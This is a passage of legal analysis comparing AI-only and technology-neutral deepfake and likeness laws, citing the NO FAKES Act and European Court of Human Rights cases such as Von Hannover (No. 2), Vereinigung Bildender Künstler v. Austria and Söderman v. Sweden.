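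The definition of the technology protects speech more in likeness laws, because these laws cover depictions of people doing almost anything. The NO FAKES Act covers only computer-generated replicas, so it would not apply to impressionists and tribute singers. Narrowing the definition to AI would add little further protection. It would exempt people who make replicas with conventional software, but documentary-makers and satirists who use AI would still depend on the bill's exclusions.

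Under-inclusiveness remains mostly a theoretical risk for AI-only laws. Neither Mendez nor Park had to consider whether covering only AI makes a law under-inclusive, since both laws covered digital changes in general. But a state defending an AI-only election law would have to explain why it left out cheapfakes.

### Privacy and expression in Europe

The European Convention on Human Rights protects private life in Article 8 and expression in Article 10. When they conflict, courts weigh them against each other without first presuming that a speech restriction is invalid. In *Von Hannover v. Germany (No. 2)* (2012), the European Court of Human Rights listed what to consider when a publisher prints someone's picture, including whether the picture contributes to a debate of public interest, how well known the person is, how they have behaved towards the press, and how the photographer took the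 picture.

*Vereinigung Bildender Künstler v. Austria* (2007) concerned a hand-made composite, a painting that showed public figures in sexual positions, with painted bodies and faces taken from newspaper photographs. One of them, a former politician, obtained an Austrian court order barring the association that had exhibited the painting from showing it again. The European court held by four votes to three that the ban violated Article 10. The painting was obviously satirical and wasn't presented as showing real events, so its lack of realism counted heavily in the artist's favour.

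An American defendant can use a gap in the law he is charged under to challenge that law, while under the European Convention on Human Rights a victim can sometimes bring a complaint against the state over the gap itself. In *Söderman v. Sweden* (2013), a man hid a camera in a bathroom to film his 14-year-old stepdaughter, and the Swedish courts acquitted him because no offence covered what he had done. The European Court of Human Rights held that Sweden had violated the girl's right to private life by leaving her without a criminal or civil remedy.

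By that reasoning, a country whose deepfake offence covers only AI-generated depictions could be in breach if it gave a woman no effective protection against an equally convincing composite made by hand. Italy would probably avoid a breach because she could still use defamation law there.
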